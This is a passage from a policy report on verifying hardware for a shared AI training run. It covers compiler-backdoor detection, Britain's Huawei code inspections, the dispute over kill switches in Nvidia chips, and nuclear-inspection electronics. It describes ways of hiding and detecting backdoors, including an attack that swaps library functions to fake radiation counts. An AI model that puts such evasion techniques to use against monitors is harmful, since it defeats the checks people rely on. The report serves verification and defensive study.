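X won't be identical to A, because different compilers choose different machine instructions. But if A has no hidden rules, the two should translate any program into the same output, since both were compiled from s. Compiling s with A should reproduce A, so compiling s with X should produce a file, Y, that is identical to A, and inspectors can check whether it is. If A contains a hidden rule that isn't in s, Y will lack it and the two files will differ.

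The second compiler only has to be free of a backdoor that would act on this particular source code, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions. He also used it to check GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, and to detect the tampering in a small compiler that the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had corrupted as a demonstration.

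Inspectors could not have applied the method to all of Huawei's tools. It requires the compiler's source code, which makers of commercial compilers often keep secret. The compiler must also be deterministic, since otherwise Y and A could differ even if nobody had tampered with it. The method also cannot detect a backdoor written openly in the source code, which inspectors would have to find by reading the code.

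### What the inspectors found

The Board concluded in 2018 that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks, and repeated this in 2019 and 2020. The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic, such as default passwords or programs that crashed when they received malformed messages.

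In 2018 the laboratory compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station to see whether the company was improving. The older version contained 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies in 14 versions. Huawei had to update every copy whenever someone found a flaw in the library, so it was likely to miss some. The newer version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but the newer version still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

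The inspectors also counted calls to unsafe functions in the software of a circuit board that handled messages from outside. Some common functions for copying data in memory don't check whether the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite neighbouring memory and may gain control of the device. Huawei's own rules banned these functions, but about 1,200 of some 9,600 relevant calls used them. In some places the source code called a function with "SAFE" in its name, but a definition elsewhere replaced it with the unsafe one. The Board thought that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

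Another problem was that a very large number of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system made by another company. That company was due to end mainstream support in 2020, before the products reached the end of their planned lives. All programs under this system shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Huawei and the operators had replaced or updated 17 per cent of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent by the end of 2020. A further 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported lives, leaving 25 per cent still to fix, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2021*.

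Huawei accepted the criticisms and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The NCSC regarded this as a budget with no plan for how to spend it. Huawei did fix individual flaws, but one repair in 2019 added a command that switched off other protections in the same product. In 2021 the Board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

### Bad engineering or sabotage

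In 2013 Darroch found that genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain the flaws discovered up to then. The Board reported in 2019 and 2020 that the NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference". Many different attackers could have exploited them.

Huawei (2019) responded that the Board's report showed that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors". The Board had reported the NCSC's view of the defects the inspectors found, but had not concluded that the equipment had no backdoors. It also said in the same report that it could not be confident the source code the inspectors had read was the code running in British networks.

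Outsiders also can't easily test the judgement about intent. The NCSC could draw on secret intelligence and years of dealing with Huawei's engineers, but its published reasons are about the kind of flaws, which look like carelessness. A supplier planting a backdoor it could later deny would make it look like carelessness too, and one deliberate flaw would be easy to explain away among several hundred real mistakes a year.

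Code quality therefore affects deterrence as well as ordinary security. In the earlier example, the supplier's risk of exposure was 15 per cent. If poor code elsewhere in the product cut the inspectors' chance of persuading others that a flaw was deliberate from 30 to 10 per cent, the risk of exposure would fall to 5 per cent. That would deter only a supplier that stood to lose more than 19 times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating. A counterpart in a joint run would have good reason to insist on tidy code even if it were not worried about ordinary hackers.

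### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep supplying the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, up to a limit of 35 per cent. By then the Board had been giving only limited assurance for more than a year, so the inspection findings alone had not persuaded ministers to exclude the company.

American sanctions changed the decision. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Adding the British subsidiary, and with it the laboratory, to the list made some of the inspectors' tools harder to get. Huawei also began replacing American components in its products, so the inspectors would have had to put much more effort into examining hardware. In May 2020 the United States also restricted chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

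On 14 July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The NCSC based its advice on a concern that, after the American change, it and the laboratory might not be able to give enough assurance about some products. The Board said in its 2020 report that it had no input into the decision. American lobbying and a rebellion by some of the government's own MPs in March had also put pressure on ministers.

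The sanctions were the immediate cause, but they mattered partly because the inspection was already fragile. The NCSC had been willing to vouch for Huawei's existing equipment, within limits, because years of work in Banbury had made its defects "fairly well understood". That knowledge did not apply to redesigned products with unfamiliar chips, and the NCSC had little confidence in how Huawei would engineer them. New components would have been less alarming if Huawei had already been building its software reproducibly and well, though the inspectors would still have had to examine them.

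The laboratory kept operating because much Huawei equipment remained in use. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company that was not on the Entity List. The laboratory still depended on Huawei for money and deliveries. Ernst & Young found that six of the nine hardware requests the laboratory made in 2020 arrived late, and that Huawei was slow to renew the letter that gave its managing director authority over budgets and staff. The Board judged that neither delay had harmed the work, but it complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose to inspect.

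### Inspecting GPU firmware the same way

A counterpart could ask for a similar laboratory to inspect the firmware, drivers and compilers of a shared cluster. Some of the work would be easier than in Banbury. In 2019 the British inspectors had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because four operators used different ones. The two sides of a joint run could agree on one version of each program and keep it unchanged throughout.

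Reproducible builds would also strengthen attestation. Inspectors who could build the firmware from source could calculate the correct hashes themselves instead of relying on Nvidia's list. A match would mean that the GPU had reported firmware built from source code they had read, though they would still have to trust the chip to measure its firmware correctly. The British inspectors had no such way to check equipment in the field, and relied on operators to install the versions that the laboratory had checked.

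Nvidia would have to disclose far more than the part of its driver it now publishes. The compiler problem looks manageable for some of the firmware. The GPU System Processor uses RISC-V, an open standard with several independent compilers, so the two sides could agree on a compiler and check it by Wheeler's method. The training programs run on the GPU's main processing units, for which Nvidia does not publish full specifications, and a second compiler for those would be much harder to find.

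Time would be a greater difficulty, because the first eight successful matches of Huawei's binaries came eight years after the first attempt, while a training run lasts a few months. The parties would need reproducible builds before they installed the cluster, and the counterpart would be wise to make them a condition of joining. Nvidia's engineering may be better than Huawei's was, but the counterpart could find out only by trying to rebuild Nvidia's software.

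AI tools that read code could help a small team cover more of it. The British inspectors already relied on automated scanning because Huawei's products had too much code for about 40 people to read. But faster reading would not have supplied the missing code or made the builds repeatable, the two problems that delayed the inspectors longest. Better tools would also find more honest mistakes, and the two sides would have to discuss each one.

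A supplier might also refuse such an arrangement. Huawei let people vetted by a foreign intelligence agency search for flaws in equipment it sold in 140 countries, because it wanted access to the British market. The American government would have to let inspectors vetted by Beijing do the same with chips that run in its own data centres, and trust them to report what they found. Britain also allowed inspectors to delay telling Huawei about a serious flaw. Rivals would find that rule especially hard to accept, because the side that knew about the flaw could use it in the meantime. Without the delay, though, a dishonest supplier would learn at once which of its backdoors the inspectors had found and could remove the others.

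Non-disclosure agreements would also cause trouble, because the memory, network cards and security chips in a cluster come from other companies with their own secrets. The two governments would have to exempt the inspectors and their tools from export controls for the whole run. Otherwise, either government could use those controls to halt the inspections without touching the cluster.

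## China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

Britain reviewed Huawei's code for about ten years before it ordered operators to remove the company's 5G equipment. China raised similar doubts about Nvidia's AI accelerators in July 2025 and within weeks was discouraging companies from using them, without publishing the results of any inspection. The Chinese case is the closest real one to a shared training run, because it involves the same kind of equipment, the supplier is subject to American law, and the state that distrusts it is the United States' main rival.

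The dispute began with the H20, a Hopper-generation chip whose performance Nvidia had reduced to stay within US export limits. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. The H200, a much more powerful Hopper chip, became part of the dispute at the end of that year.

### American plans to track exported chips

American lawmakers wanted to stop smugglers from diverting restricted chips to China, and on 8 May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have some means of location verification before export. Exporters would have had to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. Within a year, the department would also have studied further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired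 chips. The bill did not mention a kill switch, but that wording would cover a remote shutdown.

Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version a week later. A softer July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted regular audits or certificates from an American company instead of a location signal from the chip. That month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

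### The summons of 31 July 2025

On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control them with special signals. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20 and submit supporting documents.

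The regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature". The notice did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20. The experts may have included researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued in a 2024 report that leading AI chips already had much of what governments would need to control their use.

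Calling a technology mature means that Nvidia could add it to a chip, not that the H20 contains it. Some press reports missed this distinction. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) described the regulator as asserting that the tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), quoted a report that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

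Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. On 5 August the company published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which mostly argued against American proposals for compulsory kill switches, which it called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The main precedent it cited was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

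Neither side made technical evidence public. The regulator published no chip teardown, firmware analysis or record of suspicious network traffic. In its reply, Nvidia recommended independent validation of products but offered no outside test of the H20 and no firmware source code. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that the Chinese state paper People's Daily had demanded "convincing security proofs". Nvidia may have given the regulator more in private, but neither has said so.

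On the day Nvidia replied, a senior American official confirmed that Washington was discussing "software or physical changes" to chips to improve tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia was denying that its chips contained such controls while the US government was openly considering them.

Beijing then discouraged purchases without announcing a ban. It sent notices urging firms to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

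### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department issued its rule in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips' performance and security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would first have to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

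Beijing responded almost at once. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s into the country, and that the government had told technology firms to buy them only when necessary. The United States went ahead with the licences anyway. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* describes licensing data for Nvidia and its American competitor AMD that a House committee released in November.

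| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export to China | 3.4 million |
| Washington had approved by May 2026 | Nearly 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet firms had each received | About 10,000 |

In July 2026, US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing began to approve imports case by case that summer. ByteDance and Tencent got the first deliveries in August, but most of each firm's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

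Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence in December 2026

The Chip Security Act has changed a good deal since Cotton introduced it. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed a version for the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). That version would let the Commerce Department choose among audits, certificates and location signals. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

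By early December, Congress was close to passing the measure. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval party leaders needed to put it in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed little. Support had grown in November during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company's compliance with export rules. As of early November, the Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related export-control bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

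Nvidia also has location software called Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. Server owners install an open-source program that collects data about their GPUs and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use the software to prove where their chips were, but it has not given a date for the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

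### Location, shutdown and backdoors

China alleged that the chips report their location, can be switched off remotely, and contain a hidden backdoor. The evidence differs for each claim.

Location reporting is the best-supported suspicion, though only as something Nvidia can do with software on the server. The software, Fleet Intelligence, compares server data with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That would distinguish Malaysia from China, but not reliably Hong Kong from Shenzhen. Fleet Intelligence can also confirm a chip's identity cryptographically, but only for the Blackwell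 and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, so an owner could more easily send false reports about them. GPU fingerprints might fill that gap if they proved stable. Nobody has published evidence that an H20 reports its location by itself.

The regulator was nevertheless right that the technology was fairly mature. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is one congressman's account of conversations with no written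 record, and Nvidia did not comment on it, but it fits what Nvidia announced two weeks later.

The public evidence for remote shutdown consists of proposals. The 2025 bill would have had officials study ways to alter chips after a theft, and researchers have designed chips that slow down unless they regularly receive outside permission. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, claimed that Nvidia could shut its chips down through a hardware backdoor, but no one has publicly demonstrated this on an H20 or H200. Fleet Intelligence collects data in read-only form, so it is an unlikely way to shut chips down. Nvidia's ability to sign new firmware is a more plausible way, because a future update could add a shutdown function to chips that have none today.

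A host that controls the network can test for location reporting and remote shutdown, and can block both by cutting the cluster's outside connection. A chip that needs regular permission to keep running would stop once disconnected, so the host could run a few chips in isolation for months to see whether they stop. This test would miss a chip set to fail on a later date.

There is no public evidence for the third claim, a hidden backdoor, and disconnecting the chips from the network would not settle whether one exists. Chinese laboratories have had H20s to take apart for more than a year, and proof of a backdoor would have badly embarrassed Washington, so the lack of published proof counts slightly in Nvidia's favour. But an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep it secret to study or use it, and the methods for finding one in such a complex chip are poor.

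### Other reasons for Beijing's conduct

Security may not have been China's main motive. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing was letting in some H200s to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Reuters likewise attributed the import limits to China's wish to depend less on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Yuyuan Tantian's article called the H20 unsafe, but it also made two complaints unrelated to backdoors, that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly.

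Others saw China's suspicion as a bargaining move. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics argued at the time of the summons that domestic alternatives had made Nvidia's chips dispensable enough for China to use in negotiations. China's 2023 security review of the American memory maker Micron was a precedent. Micron failed the review, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its chips, and senior American politicians raised the matter with Beijing.

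National pride may also have played a part. Geopolitechs reported that scepticism about the H20 rose in China after American officials described it as an outdated chip whose sale could hold back Huawei. A Financial Times headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2025) attributed China's turn against the chip to "insulting" remarks by the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The pattern of imports fits a wish for self-sufficiency better than a fear of leaks. If Beijing believed that H200s copied data out, letting its largest internet firms have 10,000 each would be reckless, and keeping the rest in data centres abroad would hardly help. A limit on numbers makes sense as protection against a shutdown, because it caps how much computing the country could lose at once. Chinese officials could both want self-sufficiency and fear leaks, since heavy reliance on American chips is a risk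 even if nobody has tampered with them. Washington cut off the H20 by changing an export rule, and Nvidia ended H200 shipments by announcing it, so neither needed a switch in the chip.

### Washington on Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States has also warned against using its rival's accelerators, but on export-control grounds. On 13 May 2025, five days after Cotton introduced his bill, the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The department at first stated in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls, but it soon removed those words. In the guidance, it argued that Huawei had probably developed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licences, so anyone who bought or used them might be breaking the law. China's Commerce Ministry called this an abuse of export controls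 and threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped enforce it.

The 2025 guidance did not allege that Ascend chips contained backdoors. The US government has treated Huawei's telecoms equipment as a security threat for years, and a 2022 law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, starting in December 2027. That ban is based on security concerns and would cover Ascend chips made by SMIC, but it applies to government purchases, while the guidance applies to private companies, including foreign ones.

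An American participant in a joint run on Ascend chips would therefore need its own government's permission before it had to decide whether to trust the chips. American inspectors would face less of a legal obstacle, because the department said in its guidance that it did not intend to punish anyone who obtained an Ascend chip solely to analyse it, such as by destructive testing.

### What a denial is worth

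An honest supplier will deny having a backdoor, and so will nearly every dishonest one, so a denial gives the other side little information. Suppose Chinese officials thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor in the H20 before Nvidia replied. If an honest firm would always deny it and a dishonest one would deny it 95 per cent of the time, the denial should lower their estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

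A denial can still help deter cheating. Investors could sue Nvidia over a false public statement, and customers elsewhere would be less likely to forgive it. If the denial raised Nvidia's loss from exposure from four times its gain to nine times, a 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, rather than 20 per cent. This works only if somebody is inspecting the chips. It also affects Nvidia more than the American government, which would lose less from exposure if it had ordered the backdoor.

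Nvidia's staff could also be sincere but wrong about the chips' security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that America's National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment bound for foreign customers, planted surveillance tools in it and sent it on. The rule that routes H200s through the United States would give an agency a similar opportunity, even if the rule is meant only for testing and tax. Chinese inspectors could check for tampering by comparing H200s that came through the United States with ones that intermediaries had bought in other countries.

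A company's denial that its chips contain a kill switch also covers only the present. In August 2025 Nvidia contrasted a built-in kill switch with optional software that customers control. Fifteen months later it was making location software compulsory for some foreign customers. Nvidia had not broken its word, because the software tracks location openly and is not a kill switch. But its policy on tracking had moved towards what Washington wanted, and a counterpart cannot assume that its policy on shutdown will never do the same.

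### Controls demanded in the open

An announced control is easier to trust than a secret one because the other side can read its code, see what it sends and block it. The June 2026 text also says explicitly that it does not require a kill switch. This is more useful to a foreign buyer than Nvidia's denial, since Congress would have to change the law publicly to reverse it. But the provision covers only the Act itself, and would not stop the government from seeking a kill switch under other powers.

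The demand for controls makes other American suppliers suspect too. The Act would cover advanced accelerators from AMD as well as Nvidia, so a Chinese buyer could not avoid it by switching between them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, argues that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities, which attackers from any country might exploit. The published bills also show Chinese officials that American politicians want to control exported chips.

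For a shared cluster, the location-check requirement may do the most practical harm to checks that compare the cluster's firmware with what the supplier's other customers run. Huizenga's version would allow security mechanisms to differ by region and by buyer, and would exempt chips inside the United States. If Nvidia met the requirement in firmware, that firmware could legitimately differ between a joint run and American data centres, and inspectors would have to work out whether the location check explained every difference. Both sides would already know where the cluster was, so they could ask Congress to exempt it and then run the ordinary American firmware.

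## Measuring instruments for nuclear warhead inspections

Nvidia designed the H20 without Chinese involvement, so Chinese officials could only react to the finished product. Nuclear arms controllers have worked for more than thirty years on an alternative, electronics that two hostile states could both trust because both had helped design, check or choose them. The electronics would go inside a radiation detector for inspecting warheads. No treaty inspection has yet used such a detector to confirm that a warhead is real.

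### One instrument for two distrustful parties

Nuclear treaties have mostly dealt with missiles and bombers, which inspectors can see. New START, the US-Russia treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed radiation measurements mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the warheads are real, because a state could otherwise hand over dummies and keep its weapons.

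A warhead's gamma rays and neutrons could show that it is real, but they would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how its designers arranged it. Every nuclear-armed state keeps these facts secret. The inspector needs to know that the instrument reports what it actually measures, and arms controllers call the process of gaining that confidence authentication. Certification is the process by which the host, the state that owns the warhead, gains confidence that the instrument is safe and will not store or transmit secrets.

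The host's and the inspector's checks on an instrument interfere with each other. A host who takes the instrument apart to certify it could alter it, and an inspector who examines it after the measurement could recover secrets from its memory. Kütt and Glaser conclude in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that no instrument has ever satisfied both parties. Glaser, a Princeton physicist, told Princeton Engineering for *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who built the instrument and controlled the room could design one "that always gives you a green light".

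New START shows how much access a host can expect even when the inspectors supply the equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the inspectors had to send the equipment, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host could then spend eight hours partly dismantling it with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses. Before measuring, the inspectors mostly checked that the detector responded to a known radioactive source. They did little or nothing to check the software in the neutron counter's small processor. That may have been enough for a simple neutron count, but the instruments for confirming a warhead are more complicated.

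### Information barriers

Most of these instruments include an information barrier. The detector's readings go into a sealed computer, which analyses them and shows only a pass or a fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero*, American and Soviet scientists first demonstrated such a barrier during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, an exercise in measuring nuclear tests.

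The computer can judge a warhead in two ways. In the attribute approach, it checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead already accepted as real. Templates allow simpler detectors and measurements that take minutes instead of hours, but the recording is secret, so someone has to store it safely.

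In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to let the agency verify material from weapons without learning its classified form. American researchers built an attribute instrument for it that measured six properties. Four computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results. A Russian host would have had to certify all five American-built computers, which ran commercial operating systems, and the IAEA would have had to authenticate them. A later American version used one computer running Windows XP, with a much simpler microcontroller as the barrier protecting classified data. American researchers proposed a third generation but never built a prototype.

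Kütt and Glaser compared the processors in the main prototypes:

| Instrument | Builder | Method | Main processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s | Attributes | Intel 186, up to 25 MHz |
| AMS/IB | American researchers, for the Trilateral Initiative | Six attributes | Intel 386 and 486, up to 66 MHz |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | Template | 586-class |
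| UK-Norway barrier | British and Norwegian laboratories | Plutonium ratio | ATmega 2560, 16 MHz |
| IBX | Princeton, 2015 | Template | Xilinx Zynq, 866 MHz |
| IBX II | Princeton, 2019 | Template | MOS 6502, 1 MHz |

The designers all wanted simple instruments, but most used commercial parts with closed designs. Princeton's first prototype ran open-source software on a cheap circuit board whose processor and circuit diagram were proprietary.

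*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the basic objection to information barriers, which is that somebody still has to show that the barrier itself contains no hidden function. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written from the viewpoint of people who test security by trying to defeat it, lists information barriers and tamper-indicating seals among the measures most likely to make people feel safer without making them safer.

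### Britain and Norway design one together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had worked together on the problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway develop nuclear weapons, so the partners tested early designs with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal with no use in warheads. In June 2009 they tested two prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, where the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and the British played the inspectors.

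The later instrument checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample was above an agreed threshold, without showing the ratio. The partners built it from standard electronic parts and published its diagrams and software. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the partners tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then improved its accuracy and retested it on standard samples in 2014.

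They also wrote the software twice to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler. The other was in assembly language, which is harder to read but translates almost line by line into machine instructions. An inspector can check that translation by hand, which leaves much less room for the kind of hidden compiler rule that Ken Thompson described.

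Norway and the United Kingdom stress that their barrier is a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection. A 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment showed one reason. The British hosts would not discuss how the warhead containers were built with the Norwegian inspectors or give them plans of the building. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the host might fool the detector from outside, so they never worked out how to use it.

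The same would be true of sensors in a data centre. A counterpart that installed a trustworthy network monitor but had no plan of the cabling could not know whether the monitor captured all the traffic.

### A chip from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser's second prototype, IBX II, uses the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II and many early games machines. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with about 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. They built the instrument into an Apple IIe with two circuit boards of their own, one to power the detector and one to turn its signals into numbers.

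IBX II sorts about 262,000 gamma rays by energy, which takes two or three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and groups them into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

If the two objects' counts differ only by chance, each bin adds about 1 and the total is about 12. If one bin of the template holds 1,000 counts and the object gives 1,300, that bin alone adds 90. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a pass at 100 and said that a treaty's parties would have to negotiate the real figure.

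Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to make the fake. IBX II measured each 150 times, and the scores of the two groups did not overlap. This shows that a very weak computer can do the arithmetic. They did not test it on plutonium or a warhead, or against anyone trying to cheat.

One argument for using an old chip is that it has too little power to run both its normal program and a sophisticated backdoor. Another is that its makers in the 1970s could not have planned a backdoor for an instrument that nobody had yet designed. The second argument does not apply to accelerators, because their suppliers know that customers will train AI models on them.

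The 6502 is also unusually easy to check. Enthusiasts have photographed it and worked out its complete circuit, and one group has rebuilt it from individual transistors. Its smallest features are about 8 thousandths of a millimetre, large enough to see with an ordinary optical microscope. Inspectors would therefore have the trusted reference that they lack for a modern GPU.

Inspectors would still have to check that the chip in the instrument was a real 6502 and not a modern one in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy or tests of the chip's age. Other parts of the prototype are less transparent. All the readings pass through a closed commercial chip that converts voltages to numbers, and a cheating host might well alter that chip instead. The printed schematics help an inspector find such parts but don't show what is inside them.

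### Choosing units at random

The inspectors could learn most from dissecting the instrument that measured the warhead, but the host has good reason to refuse, because its memory may hold secrets. Random selection gets round this by letting the inspectors dissect identical units instead. Suppose the host builds the instruments:

1. Both sides agree on the full design, including the circuit diagrams, the parts and the source code.
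2. The host builds more units than the inspection needs, say ten.
3. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and three others to take home.
4. The host keeps or destroys the unit that measured the warhead, and the inspectors dissect their three.

If the inspectors build the instruments, the host chooses among them and looks for circuits that could store or transmit secrets. If a third party builds them, the two sides can choose by rolling dice.

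The host doesn't know which unit the inspectors will use, so altering one of the ten gives it a 10 per cent chance of cheating successfully. Altering more makes the inspectors more likely to use an altered unit, but also more likely to take one home. If dissection always reveals tampering, altering all ten guarantees exposure, and the host does best by altering two. That gives it about a 13 per cent chance of success and a 53 per cent chance of exposure.

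If the inspectors cannot recognise the change, the host can alter all ten units and go undetected every time. Random selection therefore works best on an instrument simple enough for the inspectors to understand completely, and the 6502 is far easier to understand than a modern processor.

The two sides can also buy parts at random and anonymously from ordinary shops, so that nobody can tamper with them in advance. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, by Helguero and Hammon at Sandia, instead proposes having hardware and firmware supplied separately. A cheat who controls only the hardware then cannot count on the firmware to trigger a trojan. In a shared cluster, this would stop attacks that need control of both, but not a trojan that needs only one.

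The host could still swap or alter the chosen unit before the measurement. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state can defeat seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, so they propose testing the instrument's behaviour instead. Before handing over the instrument, the inspectors run it through a secret series of random settings, such as voltages and measuring times, and record the results. They repeat the series once they get the instrument back, or before the measurement if the treaty allows. Large differences between the two sets of results suggest tampering.

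Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated their test on a detector that resembles the one in TRIS, connected to a small computer. They attacked it by replacing two functions in numpy, a common software library, while the measuring program was running, so a check of the program's own code would have found nothing wrong. In one attack, the altered functions counted about a tenth of the gamma rays twice, only during the inspection, which could have hidden the removal of a tenth of the warhead's fissile material. The test detected this attack and another. Vavrek and colleagues still describe authentication as an open problem in arms control.

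The method works only if the instrument is clean at the start, so, like a GPU fingerprint, it would miss a trojan that the supplier had built in. It would be more useful for sensors that the counterpart built and left in the supplier's data centre.

### Comparing warheads without electronics

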